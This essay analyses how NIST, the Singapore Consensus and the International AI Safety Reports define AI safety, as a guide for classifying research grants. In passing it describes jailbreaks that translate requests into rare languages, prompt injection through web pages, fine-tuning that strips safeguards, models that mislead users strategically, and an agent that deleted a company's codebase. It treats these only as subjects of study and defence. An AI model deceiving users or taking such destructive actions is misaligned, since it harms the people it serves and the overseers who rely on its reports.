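Usage doesn't settle how widely to define "safety", and an analyst could reasonably argue that a wide definition may be right whatever NIST meant, since none of these documents has authority over the word. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation event, found no single concise definition among participants. Some defined safety by the states a system must avoid, such as a car exceeding the speed limit. Others defined it by the attacks a system can withstand, or by the people who interact with it, so that a system counts as safe only if it can explain its behaviour and limitations. Applicants to one safety programme could mean any of these. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the White House's Executive Order 14110 on AI seemed to widen safety to cover issues from civil rights to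 biosecurity.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed what researchers publish as safety work. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and tracing citations from 11 influential papers added 117. After screening titles and abstracts, then reading full texts, they kept 383. They excluded papers that didn't focus on AI, didn't clearly state a need for safe AI as a motivation, or offered nothing useful beyond one narrow application.

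Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail on corrupted images or mislabelled data. The second largest, on lack of monitoring, included much of the interpretability work. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained theoretical work on agents that resist correction and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that AI safety continues older traditions of engineering safety, and that equating it with existential risk could drive away researchers, mislead the public and turn sceptics against safety measures generally.

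The review is good evidence that many people who say they work on safe AI study ordinary failures of existing systems. It is much weaker evidence about the share of research on each topic, because a search for "robust" will find a lot of robustness research and no search term targeted fairness or privacy. The review also left out most preprints and all forum posts, where Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that much of the discussion and research first appears. It probably understates work on advanced AI, and more so now, since the search ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

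In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think the best definition would explain what unites the field's central projects and help to reduce harm, and they argue that restricting the field to future catastrophes does poorly at both. Much of the field's core work, such as adversarial robustness and interpretability, consists of experiments on present models and doesn't depend on which harm one has in mind. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject a definition that admits only engineering methods, because it would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power.

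Their most useful argument for someone coding grants is that a catastrophe-only definition can make the classification depend on framing. If two teams run similar experiments on present systems but only one describes its work as a contribution to future safety, only that team's work counts as safety research. This would be a particular problem for a coder working from abstracts, which are often mostly framing.

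### The case for a narrower one

Some people prefer a narrower definition, centred on advanced AI and severe harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who see the problem as sufficiently advanced systems that "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently disempower it. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, follows the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in treating an artificial general intelligence as safe if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, whereas NIST would call a system unsafe if it endangered one person.

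The strongest argument for a narrow definition of safety, at least when totalling grants, holds even if lesser harms matter. Policymakers may want to know how much governments spend on keeping control of systems more capable than their operators. A total that includes loan scoring and pneumonia detection could run to hundreds of millions of dollars even if spending on control were close to zero. Progress on ordinary failures also may not carry over to the control problem. Engineers usually make systems safer by learning from accidents, but they couldn't learn from one that caused extinction or a permanent loss of control.

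The worry about dilution has some history. *Alignment and safety part one*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including problems such as self-driving cars crashing. Some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" because the broader term no longer identified their concern. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that a broad label can attract support for a field and still obscure what its founders most wanted to fund.

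Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a wide definition only stops work on catastrophes from getting priority automatically, and that funders should still choose this work if it would reduce harm more than the alternatives. That is a fine principle for allocating money, but it fits poorly with the rest of their case, which depends on labels influencing which projects get priority. If labels have that influence, a wide one could draw money away from catastrophic risks for reasons unrelated to merit. The reply also doesn't help a reader who wants to know what past money was for.

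Each side also accuses the other of making the word easier to misuse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that developers could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation now. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports the opposite worry, that merging safety with other desirable properties lets developers present general capability improvements as progress on safety. It also quotes the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

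Fearnley and Habli don't take a side. They start from safety science, the discipline behind industrial safety standards, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. This is very close to NIST's definition of "safe". They argue that AI researchers have widened the word beyond this to include systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms such as emotional distress. So neither camp can claim to be simply defending the original meaning. The argument is less convincing for existential risk than for injustice, because human extinction is clearly a harm to human health. Existential risk is new mainly in its scale and in how speculative the evidence for it is.

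A funding total shouldn't exclude a grant just because it covers present-day research or less-than-catastrophic harms, as the inclusive side argues. But the narrower side is right that a single broad total hides what many readers want to know. An analyst can address both concerns by counting broadly and reporting grants on severe risks from advanced AI as a separate line.

Even the inclusive definition doesn't support the broad NIST reading. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude research that serves values other than preventing harm, and some of their examples fall under NIST's characteristics. One is research that helps people disadvantaged by an algorithm's decision to understand and perhaps challenge it, which need not make future decisions any less harmful. Another is accountability research whose main purpose is justice for people whom AI has already harmed. A grant for telling rejected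 loan applicants what would have changed the bank's decision could therefore fund excellent trustworthy-AI research that isn't safety research even under the widest definition in this dispute.

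## Reliability, robustness, security and explainability

All three documents cover reliability, robustness, security and explainability, but they apply these terms to different research. For example, a project on recognising objects in poor light is robustness research under the Singapore Consensus, but reliability research under the NIST framework and the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A coder who matches words in an abstract to those in a heading will miscategorise some grants and miss others. The table gives the closest heading in each document.

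| Component | NIST characteristic | 2025 Consensus | 2026 Consensus | 2026 Report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Valid and reliable | Truthfulness and honesty | Truthfulness and honesty | Reliability challenges |
| Robustness to natural variation | Valid and reliable | Robustness | Red-teaming, in part | Reliability challenges |
| Robustness to attack | Secure and resilient | Robustness; robustness testing | Adversarial robustness; safer open-weight models | Technical safeguards; open-weight models |
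| Security of AI infrastructure | Secure and resilient | Containment | Secure evaluation infrastructure, in part | Cyberattacks |
| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability | No paragraph of its own | Technical safeguards, in part |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability | Understanding system behaviour and cognition | Technical safeguards |
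| Transparency and accountability | Accountable and transparent | AI ecosystem monitoring | AI ecosystem monitoring; agent infrastructure | Technical safeguards, in part |

### Reliability and truthfulness

NIST judges a system's reliability under given conditions. The 2025 Report defines reliability as a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function". The 2026 Report defines it as the extent to which a system functions as the developer or user intends. The words "or user" widen the definition considerably. An engineer can test a pneumonia classifier under stated conditions, but people use chatbots for purposes that no developer planned for, and a chatbot that fails at any of them is unreliable under the 2026 definition.

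The failures described in the 2026 Report include hallucinations (such as citing legal precedents that don't exist), wrong arithmetic, errors on unfamiliar inputs, agents that misuse their tools, and groups of agents that fail to coordinate. The Report also cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. The 2025 edition attributes some of the trouble to users, whose misconceptions about AI lead them to rely on it too much and to try it on tasks it can't do, and to developers, who have an incentive to release products before evaluating them properly. A study of why doctors accept a chatbot's wrong answers would therefore count as reliability research under the Report, even if the researchers did no work on the model itself.

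The remedies in the 2026 edition are just as broad. Developers can let a model look up information in an external database before it answers, fine-tune it to be more factual, or pilot it in a restricted environment to see how it fails. They can also fine-tune it to reason more effectively, which most developers already try to do. A coder who takes this last remedy literally would count a grant to make language models better at mathematics as safety research.

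The Consensus's glossary doesn't define reliability, although the word appears in the title of its chapter on development. The closest research heading is truthfulness and honesty. Song and colleagues distinguish a dishonest model, which says something it "believes" to be false, from an incompetent one, which says something false because it has the facts wrong. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by examining the model's internal workings. Where they can't, Song and colleagues consider honesty "operationally undefined".

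The 2026 Consensus reports that hallucinations have become less common in leading models, but that researchers have now documented cases of strategic dishonesty, in which a model misleads users to serve a broader goal. Both editions call for work on reducing both kinds of false statement, and suggest methods such as training on suitable data and designing systems that cite references.

### Fewer errors and "merely more powerful"

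Under the Singapore Consensus's test, research should make AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This test is hard to apply to work that only reduces errors, because a system that makes fewer mistakes is usually both more trustworthy and more powerful.

Suppose a language model answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 700 right. One team trains it on more reference works, and it then gets 800 right. Another team trains the original model to decline questions it will probably get wrong. It declines 250, of which it would have got 200 wrong, leaving 650 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second team's training adds no knowledge, and the model gives fewer correct answers than the original. But 87% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 80% for the first team's model and 70% for the original.

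The second team's project passes the test because it makes the model more trustworthy without making it more capable. The first team's project is much closer to ordinary capability research.

Trustworthiness is even harder to separate from capability in AI agents, because their errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%. Reducing errors this much makes a nearly useless agent useful, including to people who want to commit fraud. Bengio and colleagues more or less concede the point when they describe progress on the reliability and security of agents as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

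To decide whether a project is safety research, it seems better for a coder to check what the project does about errors besides making them rarer. Estimating whether it will do more for trustworthiness or for power can't settle the question. A project passes if it predicts when a system will fail, helps people notice failures, or limits the damage. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025, and recommend "sandboxing", which restricts what an agent can affect without making it more accurate. Measuring reliability also passes, because the 2026 Consensus calls for benchmarks that close the gap between how agents perform in tests and in real use.

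Research on reducing false statements by language models has to be an exception to this rule, because both editions explicitly recommend it. A project with that aim passes even if a lower error rate is its only result. This is awkward because the first team could pass or fail depending on how it describes the same training run. The planned evaluation is better evidence of a project's aim than the stated motivation. A team is working on truthfulness if it plans to study which false claims a model makes and how confidently it makes them, but probably not if it plans to report only a higher test score.

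The wording of the 2026 Report would count more grants as safety research than this, including the one on mathematical reasoning. An analyst should still apply the same rule, because otherwise nearly all research on improving language models would count. The codebook should state that the rule is stricter than the Report's wording. The rule also fits the stricter reading of NIST's "valid and reliable", which requires knowledge that carries over to other systems.

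### Natural variation and deliberate attack

In both editions of the Consensus, robust systems "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances", including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make the system fail. NIST splits these between two characteristics, "valid and reliable" for unexpected settings and "secure and resilient" for attacks. Similarly, the 2026 Report discusses unintended failures in its chapter on reliability and puts most of its material on deliberate attacks elsewhere.

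The same weakness can fall on both sides of this line. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages rare in their training data. A Swahili speaker with an ordinary question would encounter this weakness through natural variation, but somebody who wants bomb-making instructions can translate the request into Swahili as an attack on the model's safeguards. A coder who only needs to decide whether a grant is safety research need not choose a heading, but an analyst who publishes totals by component will need a rule, such as classifying each grant by the cause of failure the team plans to test.

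Research on natural variation is less prominent in the 2026 Consensus than in the first edition. The robustness section is now called "Adversarial Robustness", and robustness testing appears under "Red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. This research still qualifies as safety research because the definition of robustness hasn't changed, and the stated goal of robustness testing still includes checking whether systems are trustworthy in novel contexts, such as rare, unforeseen events.

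Most grants on natural variation that fail will probably fail the scope test instead. Noise and outliers were the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of published safety research, and much of this work uses image classifiers built for a single task. Both editions of the Consensus use a self-driving car as an example, which makes the scope slightly less clear. A car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. General-purpose agents could fail in the same way, and the example illustrates that kind of failure, so it isn't a reason to admit research on cars.

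Robustness to attack is the easiest of these components to classify, because the Consensus and the 2026 Report both discuss it at length. Song and colleagues distinguish attacks through a model's inputs, through a developer's programming interface, and through the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They call for more effective attacks as well as better defences, so a coder shouldn't reject a grant just because its immediate result would be a better way to break AI systems. Developers need such attacks for adversarial training, the standard defence, in which they train a model on inputs that have made it misbehave. Bengio and colleagues note that this training requires specific examples of failures. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems that companies had already released. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers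 have nonetheless made their safeguards much harder to break.

### Tampering and imitation

An attacker who can download a model's weights can remove its safeguards through further training, without needing a clever prompt. Song and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of training on harmful data often undid the protections of the time. By 2026, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge could withstand several hundred steps, but Bengio and colleagues still consider this inadequate.

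A more promising result comes from O'Brien and colleagues (2025), who removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data before training. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models that had received protective treatment after training. The abstract of such a project might mention only data filtering, without using the words "robust" or "secure". A keyword search for robustness grants would then miss the project, even though the Consensus recommends this research for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

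The two editions differ on distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. The 2025 edition has a paragraph on preventing harmful distillation, because an attacker can use it to copy a closed model's capabilities and then practise attacks on the copy. A grant to prevent distillation therefore counts explicitly under that edition. The 2026 edition has no such paragraph in its sections on robustness and open-weight models. Under that edition, the grant should count if the team wants to stop people from copying dangerous capabilities or developing attacks, but not if the only aim is to protect a company's investment. Many abstracts will mention both aims, and those grants can count, since the scope statement excludes only work that makes AI merely more powerful.

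### Ordinary cybersecurity

AI companies also need the same protection as any other business with valuable data. NIST's "secure and resilient" characteristic includes attacks that don't exploit anything specific to AI, so a grant for better access controls in an AI data centre would count as safety research under the broad reading.

The 2025 Consensus comes close to including it too. Under "Containment", Song and colleagues mention outsiders who try to gain unauthorised access to models and call for techniques to keep high-security systems safe from internal and external threats. The 2026 edition doesn't repeat this paragraph in its section on controlling highly capable systems, but it still recommends secure infrastructure that lets outside auditors examine a model without being able to steal it. The 2026 Report treats AI systems as targets of attack in its chapter on cyberattacks.

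Security work that would be just as valuable if the servers held payroll records instead of an AI model is ordinary cybersecurity, and the analyst should leave it out of the safety total under the Consensus and the Report. Stronger passwords and faster intrusion alerts are examples. Research on detecting an attempt to copy a model's weights through thousands of innocent-looking queries would count as safety research, as would work on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions on a web page in the hope that an AI agent will follow them.

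The payroll test isn't perfect. Theft of a leading model's weights could give dangerous capabilities to people who would remove its safeguards, and good passwords might do more to prevent such theft than any AI-specific measure. But if every measure that protects an AI company counted, the total would depend largely on how much general security research happened to mention AI.

Some projects use AI to defend other computer systems. The 2026 Consensus recommends such work because new models have sharply increased the number of vulnerabilities that people find in some critical software. A project of this kind counts as societal resilience if its abstract links the work to attacks that AI makes easier. The word "resilience" can mislead because NIST uses it for a system's capacity to recover, while the Consensus mostly uses it for that of society.

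### Explainability and interpretability

The Consensus and NIST distinguish explainability from interpretability in different ways. Bengio and colleagues quote NIST's definitions in a companion report to the 2026 Consensus, on managing the risks of AI agents. NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", and interpretability as what a system's output means, given the system's purpose. In the 2025 Consensus, Song and colleagues use "explainability" for methods that attribute a model's behaviour to specific features of its input, and "mechanistic interpretability" for techniques that reveal how the model works and represents concepts internally.

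A hospital using a general vision-language model to read X-rays might want three kinds of help:

- A heat map could show which parts of the image led the model to report pneumonia. This is explainability in the Consensus's sense.
- A study of the model's internals could find the features that represent fluid in the lungs. This is mechanistic interpretability in the Consensus, but it is closer to what NIST calls explainability, because it describes a mechanism.
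- A clearer display could tell the radiologist what a score of 0.7 means for the patient's treatment. This is interpretability in NIST's sense, and neither edition of the Consensus has a research heading for it.

An abstract that promises "interpretable AI" could describe any of these, so the coder has to look at the method.

The 2025 edition puts explainability next to mechanistic interpretability, under verification. Song and colleagues say that explainability tools can help diagnose errors and work out who is accountable for a failure, but that current tools are "often unreliable". They present this unreliability as a reason to do more research, so it isn't a reason to exclude explainability grants.

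The corresponding section of the 2026 edition has no paragraph on explainability. Several neighbouring topics have moved. Research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is now in the chapter on control, and research on tracing behaviour back to training data is in the section on training data. Explainability wasn't moved elsewhere in the main report, and the list of key updates at the front doesn't mention the change. The section still covers mechanistic interpretability, but Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about it than before. They say that some developers use it to supplement their safety evaluations, but that its practical advantage over simpler methods is unclear. They also add a paragraph on studying models with methods from psychology.

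Omission from a list of priorities doesn't by itself put explainability, or any other topic, outside safety research. The chapter's introduction still describes interpretability techniques as ways to understand "why the AI system behaves the way it does", and gives mechanistic interpretability only as an example. A heat map that helps engineers find out why a model fails would fit this description, but one intended to make radiologists more comfortable with the model wouldn't.

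The companion report fills part of the gap with legibility, one of its ten principles, which means making an agent's decisions understandable to people, including its plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. This goes further than the 2025 paragraph in one respect, because the explanations are also for users and for outsiders whom the agent's actions affect. Bengio and colleagues cite research finding that conventional explainability methods have limited use for agents, which act over many steps. They describe one proposal that would combine a summary of the agent's plan, a record of what its tools received and returned, and an indication of whether it complied with policy.

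But the principle applies only to agents, and the companion report collects risk-management practices, while the main report lists research priorities. The companion report is reasonable evidence that explaining agents' behaviour is relevant to safety. Using it to count the X-ray heat map as safety research would be a stretch, because that project's model only classifies images and takes no actions.

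The 2026 Report treats interpretability as a safeguard. It describes tools for establishing that a model has particular safety-related properties, and adds that experts disagree considerably about how promising they are. An explanation for a user doesn't obviously fit that description, but it could count as support for human oversight, which the Report also includes among its safeguards. The Report warns of "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a system too much, so a trial of whether heat maps help radiologists catch the model's mistakes would be research on human oversight. The trial would also qualify under the Consensus, which recommends work on letting people override a system's decisions. A study of whether radiologists like the heat maps would not qualify on either ground.

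### Transparency and accountability

NIST's "accountable and transparent" characteristic extends to the organisation around a system, while the other documents mostly cover tools for finding out what an AI system did or where something came from. Both editions of the Consensus recommend research on watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content, on tracing the origins of models, and on verifying the identity of AI agents.

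The 2025 edition has a separate paragraph on logging, where Song and colleagues argue that records of what AI systems do will be essential for investigating incidents. In the 2026 edition, logging appears mainly as one form of monitoring, and the companion report covers it in more detail under "auditability". A good log of an agent's work would include the tools it used, what they returned and, where possible, the plans it considered and rejected. Any attempt to alter the log should also be detectable. Bengio and colleagues distinguish auditability, which lets people reconstruct what an agent did, from legibility, which lets them understand it.

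The 2026 Report leaves broader concerns such as accountability and fairness to other assessments. But it reviews watermarks, techniques for identifying models, and ways of monitoring agents so that people can analyse incidents, all of which help to hold somebody accountable. An analyst should therefore classify accountability grants by what the team will build or study, because searching for the word "accountability" would find the wrong ones.

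For example, a $400,000 grant might pay for software that keeps a tamper-evident log of an agent's actions and a comparison of how courts in five countries assign liability when an agent causes harm. The software qualifies under all three documents if NIST is read broadly, but the legal comparison qualifies only under NIST. The Consensus excludes policy research, and the Report describes liability as a challenge for policymakers but does not review it as a safeguard. If the two halves cost the same and the analyst splits the money, $200,000 counts as safety research under the Consensus and the Report, and the full $400,000 counts under NIST.

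Watermarking raises a smaller difficulty. Bengio and colleagues think the main obstacle is getting companies to agree on standards and build them into products, so public money for watermarking may pay for coordination and deployment more than for research. A grant to develop or test a standard still produces a tool, but a grant to install an existing watermarking system at a broadcaster doesn't count as research under any of the documents.

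### What qualifies under all three documents

If NIST is read broadly, most of these components can count as safety research under all three documents, on the conditions below. Each grant also has to pass the scope test.

| Component | Can it count under all three? | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Yes | The project targets false statements, or it predicts, measures, detects or contains failures |
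| Robustness to natural variation | Yes | The team tests how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions, and doesn't just report better average performance |
| Robustness to attack | Yes | The attack would make a model misbehave, remove its safeguards or copy dangerous capabilities |
| Security of AI infrastructure | Sometimes | The threat is specific to AI models or agents |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Yes | The project aims to find, fix or rule out harmful behaviour, or to develop methods for doing so |
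| Explainability | Sometimes | The explanations help people to diagnose failures, oversee agents or catch mistakes |
| Transparency and accountability | Sometimes | The project produces a technical means of tracing content, models or actions |

The condition on mechanistic interpretability is deliberately loose, because basic research on how models represent concepts may not address a particular harm, and it would be a mistake to exclude it for that reason. The choice of edition matters most for explainability. Under the 2025 Consensus, an analyst can count any method that attributes a general-purpose model's behaviour to its inputs, but under the 2026 edition the method must serve one of the purposes in the table.

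The narrow reading of NIST changes the result much more. No component qualifies as a whole, because each project must itself work on preventing danger. Research on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent would count, but research on using the same technique to stop it from swearing at customers wouldn't. Sandboxing would count if it kept an agent from damaging industrial equipment, and the radiology trial would count because it tests whether a person can step in before a mistake harms a patient. Most work on watermarks and general truthfulness wouldn't count. An analyst who requires agreement among all three documents should say which reading of NIST the total uses, since that choice could remove more money than all the conditions in the table together.

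## Fairness and privacy

The three documents differ more on fairness and privacy than on reliability, robustness, security or explainability. NIST lists each as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report has a chapter on each. The 2026 Report and both editions of the Singapore Consensus have no heading for either, though several of their passages cover some fairness and privacy research.

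| Document | Fairness and bias | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST framework 1.0 | Characteristic: "fair, with harmful bias managed" | Characteristic: "privacy-enhanced" |
| 2025 Report | Chapter among malfunctions | Chapter among systemic risks; section on technical methods |
| 2026 Report | No chapter; left to other assessments | No chapter; left to other assessments |
| 2025 Consensus | No heading; inequality in field tests; competing preferences | No heading; privacy in field tests; a constraint on tracing usage |
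| 2026 Consensus | As in 2025, plus a remark on systematic biases | As in 2025, plus hardware monitoring and image-based abuse |

An analyst who switches from the 2025 Report to the 2026 edition will no longer count most fairness and privacy grants as safety research, even if nobody has changed their mind about whether the research makes AI safer.

### Two characteristics separate from "safe"

Fairness in the NIST framework covers equality and equity, which organisations address by tackling harmful bias and discrimination. NIST sets no single standard, because ideas of fairness differ between cultures and may depend on what a system is for. It also treats fairness as broader than the absence of bias. A chatbot for benefit claims could be equally accurate for every ethnic group and still be unfair because blind claimants can't use it. A grant to make it accessible would count as safety research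 under the broad reading, which includes all seven NIST characteristics, even if the team never measured bias.

NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, and notes that each can occur without prejudice or any intent to discriminate:

- Systemic bias comes from the norms and practices of organisations and of society. If doctors in a region have long sent fewer poor patients for X-rays, the hospital's records will understate how often those patients are ill.
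- Computational and statistical bias comes from datasets and algorithms, often because a sample isn't representative. A classifier might miss pneumonia in children because nearly all its training images show adults.
- Human-cognitive bias affects how people interpret a system's output and fill in what is missing. A radiologist might accept "no pneumonia" too readily when the patient is young.

Under the other documents, whether research on these biases qualifies depends on the bias. The children's X-rays are unfamiliar inputs, so work on that problem in a general-purpose model could qualify under robustness. The radiologist's mistake resembles automation bias, so research on it falls under human oversight. Systemic bias is harder to place, because a model can accurately reproduce an unjust pattern while doing exactly what its developer intended.

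NIST describes privacy as the norms and practices that protect human autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting observation or letting people control what others know about them. It suggests methods such as removing identifying details from data and reporting only aggregate results. It warns that these methods can reduce accuracy where data is sparse, which may affect fairness.

A system can be unfair or violate privacy without endangering life, health, property or the environment, so most fairness and privacy grants fail the narrow reading, which counts only the characteristic "safe". A few could pass because they also prevent one of these dangers. For example, stopping a chatbot from working out where a stalker's victim lives protects the victim's life. A grant to stop it from repeating a customer's purchase history would usually fail because it protects only privacy.

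### The instruction to revise the NIST framework

In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. It did not tell NIST to remove fairness, bias or privacy, and the instruction's effect depends on how strictly NIST applies it.

In one passage of version 1.0, NIST asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risks. NIST could delete this passage without changing the seven characteristics, because it concerns the people who manage the risks rather than the properties of the system. But NIST also uses the word "equity" to explain fairness, so a stricter edit would change that definition too. Removing fairness from the characteristics would go well beyond the instruction's wording.

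NIST's online notice about the instruction doesn't amend the framework text below it. That text is still version 1.0, which includes both fairness and privacy as characteristics, so it is the version to use for coding grants until a new one replaces it.

If a successor dropped fairness, the broad total would fall but the narrow total would hardly change. The deletion would also be poor evidence about what counts as safety research, because NIST would have made it in response to White House objections to certain references, not because anyone had reconsidered how fairness relates to safety.

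### Bias as a malfunction

The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines bias as systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews and often create unfair outcomes. Its chapter on bias is in the section on malfunctions, between the chapters on reliability and loss of control. A grant to study bias in a general-purpose system therefore counts as safety research, because bias is one of the Report's listed risks.

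Some of the chapter's evidence concerns narrow systems, such as facial recognition and tools for predicting reoffending, and grants on those systems still fail the scope test. The chapter also has substantial evidence on general-purpose AI. Image generators showed pilots as men and hairdressers as women more often than is true of the real workforce. Language models responded differently to African American Vernacular English and Standard American English. Models screening CVs often favoured names associated with white women over names associated with Black women, though in some studies Black or Hispanic men fared worst.

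The evidence is thinner for other groups. Papers at a leading fairness conference in 2023 were twice as likely to address race and gender as age, and Bengio calls the evidence on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups "nascent and inconclusive". This should not affect how grants are coded, since a grant can study a listed risk because the evidence is poor.

The definition includes "worldviews", so it covers political bias, which a coder might not expect under fairness. One study found that a system gave more conservative answers in languages associated with more conservative societies. Bengio also cites some evidence that biased systems can influence their users' political opinions. A grant to measure that influence could also qualify under the 2026 edition, which still lists influence and manipulation as a risk.

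Bias can enter at any stage from data collection to deployment. People who label training data might mark the speech of poorer speakers as unprofessional, for example, or a developer might test a model only on questions about the United States. In another of the Report's examples, a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi won't work as intended if its training data came from mothers in urban Canada. This is a reliability failure as well as bias, so a grant to fix it could come under the 2026 Report as reliability work, unlike a grant on stereotyped pictures of hairdressers.

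Developers can reduce bias by rebalancing the data before training, changing the training process, or adjusting the outputs afterwards. Bengio reports considerable progress but no reliable method. Training a model on human feedback can introduce the biases of the people who give it. Google's Gemini generated pictures of women of colour as US senators from the 1800s, possibly because of an attempt to make its images more diverse.

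Measures of fairness can conflict, which Bengio mentions as an "impossibility theorem". Suppose, for example, that 50 of 100 loan applicants from one district would default, compared with 20 of 100 from another. In both districts, the bank's model correctly flags 80% of the people who would default and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. It flags 50 people in the first district, 40 of whom would default, and 32 in the second, 16 of whom would. The error rates are equal, but a flag is right 80% of the time in the first district and 50% of the time in the second. Except in degenerate cases such as flagging nobody, the bank can make both measures equal across the districts only if the model becomes perfect or the default rates become the same.

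Researchers disagree about how much these conflicts matter in practice. Some argue that a system can largely satisfy several criteria at once, and some empirical studies have reduced bias without losing much accuracy. But where a conflict remains, somebody has to decide which kind of equality the bank should provide, however good the engineering is. The Consensus discusses a similar problem under specification.

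### Privacy as a risk and as a set of methods

Bengio defines privacy as the right of a person or group to control how others access or process their sensitive information and activities. The 2025 Report divides the risks to it by how they arise:

- Training risks arise because models can memorise their training data. Researchers have reconstructed entire training examples from some models.
- Use risks arise when a system handles sensitive information, for example when a medical assistant consults a patient's records and then searches the web.
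- Intentional harm includes stalking and deepfakes. Models can also help someone infer private facts, and researchers could still find details such as drug habits in text after the removal of identifying information.

The Report classes all of these privacy risks as systemic, though using a chatbot to stalk someone fits malicious use better and a leaked medical record fits malfunction better. A coder shouldn't infer from the "systemic risks" heading that only society-wide surveillance counts.

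When the 2025 edition was published, the evidence of actual harm to privacy was weaker than the evidence of harm from bias. Major AI companies had reported no high-profile leaks of user data, and researchers had found no explicit privacy violations involving general-purpose AI. Bengio adds that such violations can stay hidden for a long time, because the people affected may never find out and investigators may be unable to trace a leak to its source.

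The 2025 International AI Safety Report is especially inclusive because, under its section on technical methods, a grant can qualify by working on such a method as well as by studying the risk. One method is to remove personal information from training data, which the report describes as feasible and cost-effective, though incomplete.

Another is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training so that the model learns little about any one person. Its simplest mathematical form guarantees that if two datasets differ only in one person's record, the probability of any given training result differs between them by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the finished model reveals very little about whether that person's record was in the data. A smaller ε gives better protection but needs more noise, which tends to make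 the model less accurate.

Synthetic data doesn't avoid this trade-off. Artificial patient records that are realistic enough to be very useful for training may carry as much information about the real patients as the original records did.

Other methods protect data while people use a system. A phone can run a smaller model itself, so personal requests never leave the device. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but has so far required too much computation for the largest models. Confidential computing, which isolates data inside protected hardware, already works with large models but is not a complete solution.

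A grant for better encryption funds ordinary cryptography unless the team adapts the method to AI. The same distinction separates AI security from ordinary cybersecurity. For example, making homomorphic encryption fast enough for a language model would count as safety research under the 2025 Report, but making it faster for payroll records would not.

Safety researchers also use methods that were developed for privacy. According to Bengio, machine unlearning began as a way to remove the influence of particular training data to protect privacy and copyright. Researchers later used it to remove knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Suppose a team wants to remove a patient's records from a language model and will test whether an attacker can recover them. The Consensus has no heading for patient privacy, but both editions recommend work on unlearning, and the 2026 edition identifies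 recovery of the deleted knowledge as a central weakness. The grant should therefore count as safety research because of its method. If the team only applied an existing unlearning tool to one hospital's data, the grant should not count, because the project would be a privacy service for the hospital.

### The 2026 scope note

The 2026 Report includes a note explaining that its focus on emerging risks makes it narrower than the previous edition, "which also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". The list is incomplete, because the 2026 edition also has no chapters on market concentration or the global divide in AI research. A coder should therefore use the table of contents to see which risks have chapters, and the note to see why some are missing.

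The note leaves fairness and privacy to other assessments, which doesn't imply that they lie outside safety. A medical handbook might likewise leave strokes to a companion volume, even though strokes are a medical problem. The reasons for the narrower focus would be equally good if everyone involved regarded bias as a safety problem.

The previous edition supports this reading. In its conclusion, Bengio lists biased outputs among the harms that general-purpose AI is already causing, alongside deepfakes and scams. If the second edition rejected this view, one would expect it to argue why, but the scope note contains no such argument.

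There is a reasonable case for the opposite reading. The note draws on the Bletchley Declaration, and Bengio and colleagues contrast the Declaration's "particular safety risks" at the frontier with "broader AI impacts" on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. On a natural reading, "safety" describes only the first group. The publication is still called the *International AI Safety Report*, and its chair says the narrowing followed extensive consultation. An analyst could reasonably take the narrower scope as the best available evidence of what an international group of experts now means by AI safety. Omission also has to count against a topic in some cases, or no list of risks could be used to exclude a grant.

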